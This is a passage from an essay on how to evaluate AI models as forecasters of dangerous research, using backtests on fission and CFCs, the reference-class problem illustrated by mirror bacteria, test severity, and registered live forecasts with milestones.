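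Known outcomes are harder to manipulate than future ones, which is one advantage of testing forecasts on past cases. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that if a scientist builds a theory to fit existing data, there is less reason to suspect that someone faked the data to suit the theory. An AI company can't change the history of fission to make its model look accurate, but it might influence how a future safety review describes a field that its model had rated harmless.

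How strongly to insist on new predictions may depend on how good the available theory is. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* concludes that economists who don't accept the orthodox theory should often demand prediction. There is no trusted theory of which research turns out to be dangerous, so the same advice seems right for hazard forecasters.

### What makes a new field "like" fission

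To apply a record of past cases to a new one, someone has to decide which past cases resemble it. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For example, the estimated heart attack risk of a smoker who runs marathons depends on whether we group them with smokers or with marathon runners. An insurer with enough records can look at smokers who run marathons, but there are hardly any records for new research, so narrowing the class soon leaves no cases to look at.

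Mirror life is a current example. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences and natural predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

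The record looks very different depending on where mirror bacteria belong:

| Class | Past case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Microbes that scientists have altered | Recombinant DNA in *E. coli* K-12 | No known outbreak |
| Products that natural processes fail to remove | CFCs | Serious damage to the ozone layer |
| Research whose own practitioners raised the alarm | Fission and recombinant DNA | One real danger, and one alarm that was mostly false |

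Suppose these classes suggest risks of 0.5%, 10% and 50%. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of about 20%. Giving 90% of the weight to altered microbes (the 0.5% class) and 5% to each of the others gives about 3.5%. The estimate depends more on the weights than on anything the forecaster learned from the cases, and the forecaster cannot get the weights from history.

Comparing mechanisms is more promising than comparing subjects. Fission has little to do with biology, but a chain reaction and an epidemic both grow when each event causes more than one further event. A forecaster that learned this from fission, and not just that uranium is dangerous, could apply it to a microbe. Current models may be poor at this kind of comparison. When Igoe and colleagues asked about one drug, every model they tested gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way.

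Testers could ask which past cases a forecaster's estimate depends on, and how the estimate would change without each of them. They should also settle the list of possible classes of past cases before they see any forecasts. Otherwise someone who wants a project to go ahead could pick a class in which nothing went wrong.

### What a pass and a failure show

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Whether a hazard test is severe depends on the forecaster as much as on the questions. The fission test is not severe for a modern model, whose training data covers Hiroshima, or for a forecaster tuned on fission.

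Failing a test on past discoveries is stronger evidence about how a forecaster will do on new research than passing one. If a forecaster found no danger in fission even as of mid-1939, when newspapers were discussing explosions, there is little reason to expect it to be useful in a new field, where the evidence is thinner and nobody has put it together. A forecaster that passes could still miss the next danger, which may be harder to detect and, if Zahavy is right, may depend on an idea that is not in the literature.

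A failure means little, though, if the model was simply too weak. Suppose a useful method of forecasting misses a well-documented hazard 20% of the time and a useless one misses it 70% of the time, provided the model understands the literature. A miss then favours "useless" by 3.5 to 1. But if there is only a 10% chance that the model understands the literature, and a model that doesn't will always miss, the probability of a miss is

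$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 = 0.92$$

for the useful method and

$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 = 0.97$$

for the useless one. The ratio falls to about 1.05 to 1, so the miss shows almost nothing.

Testers can check whether a model missed a hazard because it didn't understand the science by asking about the science first. For example, they could ask a vintage model given the physics of 1939 to explain why neutrons reach a nucleus more easily than protons do, and to work out how fast a reaction grows if each step releases two neutrons. If the model answers correctly but still predicts no danger, that is evidence that it is poor at forecasting hazards. Wrong answers would show only that testers need a better model.

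### Live tests

In a live test, nobody can leak the answer or tune a forecaster to it, because nobody knows it yet. CUSP has a small set of such questions, the Time Capsule. One question was when an AI system would reach 83% on a test of computer use. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in May 2026, earlier than every model had predicted. This fits the main results, where models also tended to predict dates that were too late, but testers can so far check only the events that came early. Wu and colleagues don't yet use the Time Capsule to measure accuracy. The topics they describe include AI benchmarks, institutional honours and future technology, but not research hazards.

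Unpublished results offer many of the same benefits without the wait. Tu and colleagues could score their sixteen private tasks at once because laboratories had already done the experiments. Companies and regulators hold unpublished safety studies of new chemicals and medicines, and could ask a forecaster to predict the findings before releasing them. This would test whether the forecaster can recognise ordinary harms such as poisoning, but not catastrophes.

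For slower dangers, forecasters could register their predictions along with milestones, which are early signs that should appear if the danger is real. It might work like this:

1. The testers draw a random sample of new research programmes, most of which will probably prove harmless.
2. The forecaster gives each one a probability of serious harm, a mechanism, and several early signs with dates.
3. An outside body stores the forecasts so that nobody can change them.
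4. A panel that has not seen the forecasts decides, as each date passes, whether the sign appeared.

A forecaster in early 1974 could have predicted that CFC concentrations would fall with altitude as ultraviolet light broke the gases apart, and balloon measurements would have confirmed this in 1975. But a panel that checked in 1980 for another obvious milestone, a measurable loss of ozone, would have found none and marked down a correct warning. Milestones are most useful when they test separate steps of the mechanism, because a failed prediction then shows which step was wrong.

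Milestones also need precise wording, because one such as "researchers will raise safety concerns" would come true for almost any new field. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, the Qwen2.5 models' forecasts matched later papers more often than GPT-4.1's did, but they were also broader, and the test could not measure how much of the advantage came from that.

Mirror life would suit registered forecasts because the warning came long before anyone could make such an organism. Scientists discussed it further at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A central question is which research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules may be useful in medicine and are not organisms. Forecasters could predict whether an independent review will uphold the warning, whether major funders will refuse to pay for the work, and whether governments will restrict it. These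 predictions could all be checked within a few years, but they would test what experts and officials believe, not whether the organism would be dangerous. If scientists heed the warning, nobody will make the organism, and forecasts of its danger may never be tested.

Testers could also use the 2024 warning in a backtest of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, more than a year before the warning. They could give the model a range of research aims in synthetic biology, including mirror bacteria, and see whether it ranks mirror bacteria among the most dangerous. This would show whether a model can reach the same conclusion as a group of specialists from what was known before they published it, but not whether the specialists were right.

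Live tests can't build up a large record of serious hazards quickly. If testers register 200 research programmes and 5% of them show a serious, unexpected safety problem within two years, that gives only ten cases. Even if the forecaster had warned about all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such problems.

By then the forecaster would also be out of date. *TasteVal* reports that the efficiency with which leading models use computing power for AI experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, it would double eight times in two years. Testers could give each new model the same registered questions and see whether forecasts improve, provided the newer models couldn't see information from after the questions were registered. But a regulator would want to consult the newest model, which would always have the shortest track record.
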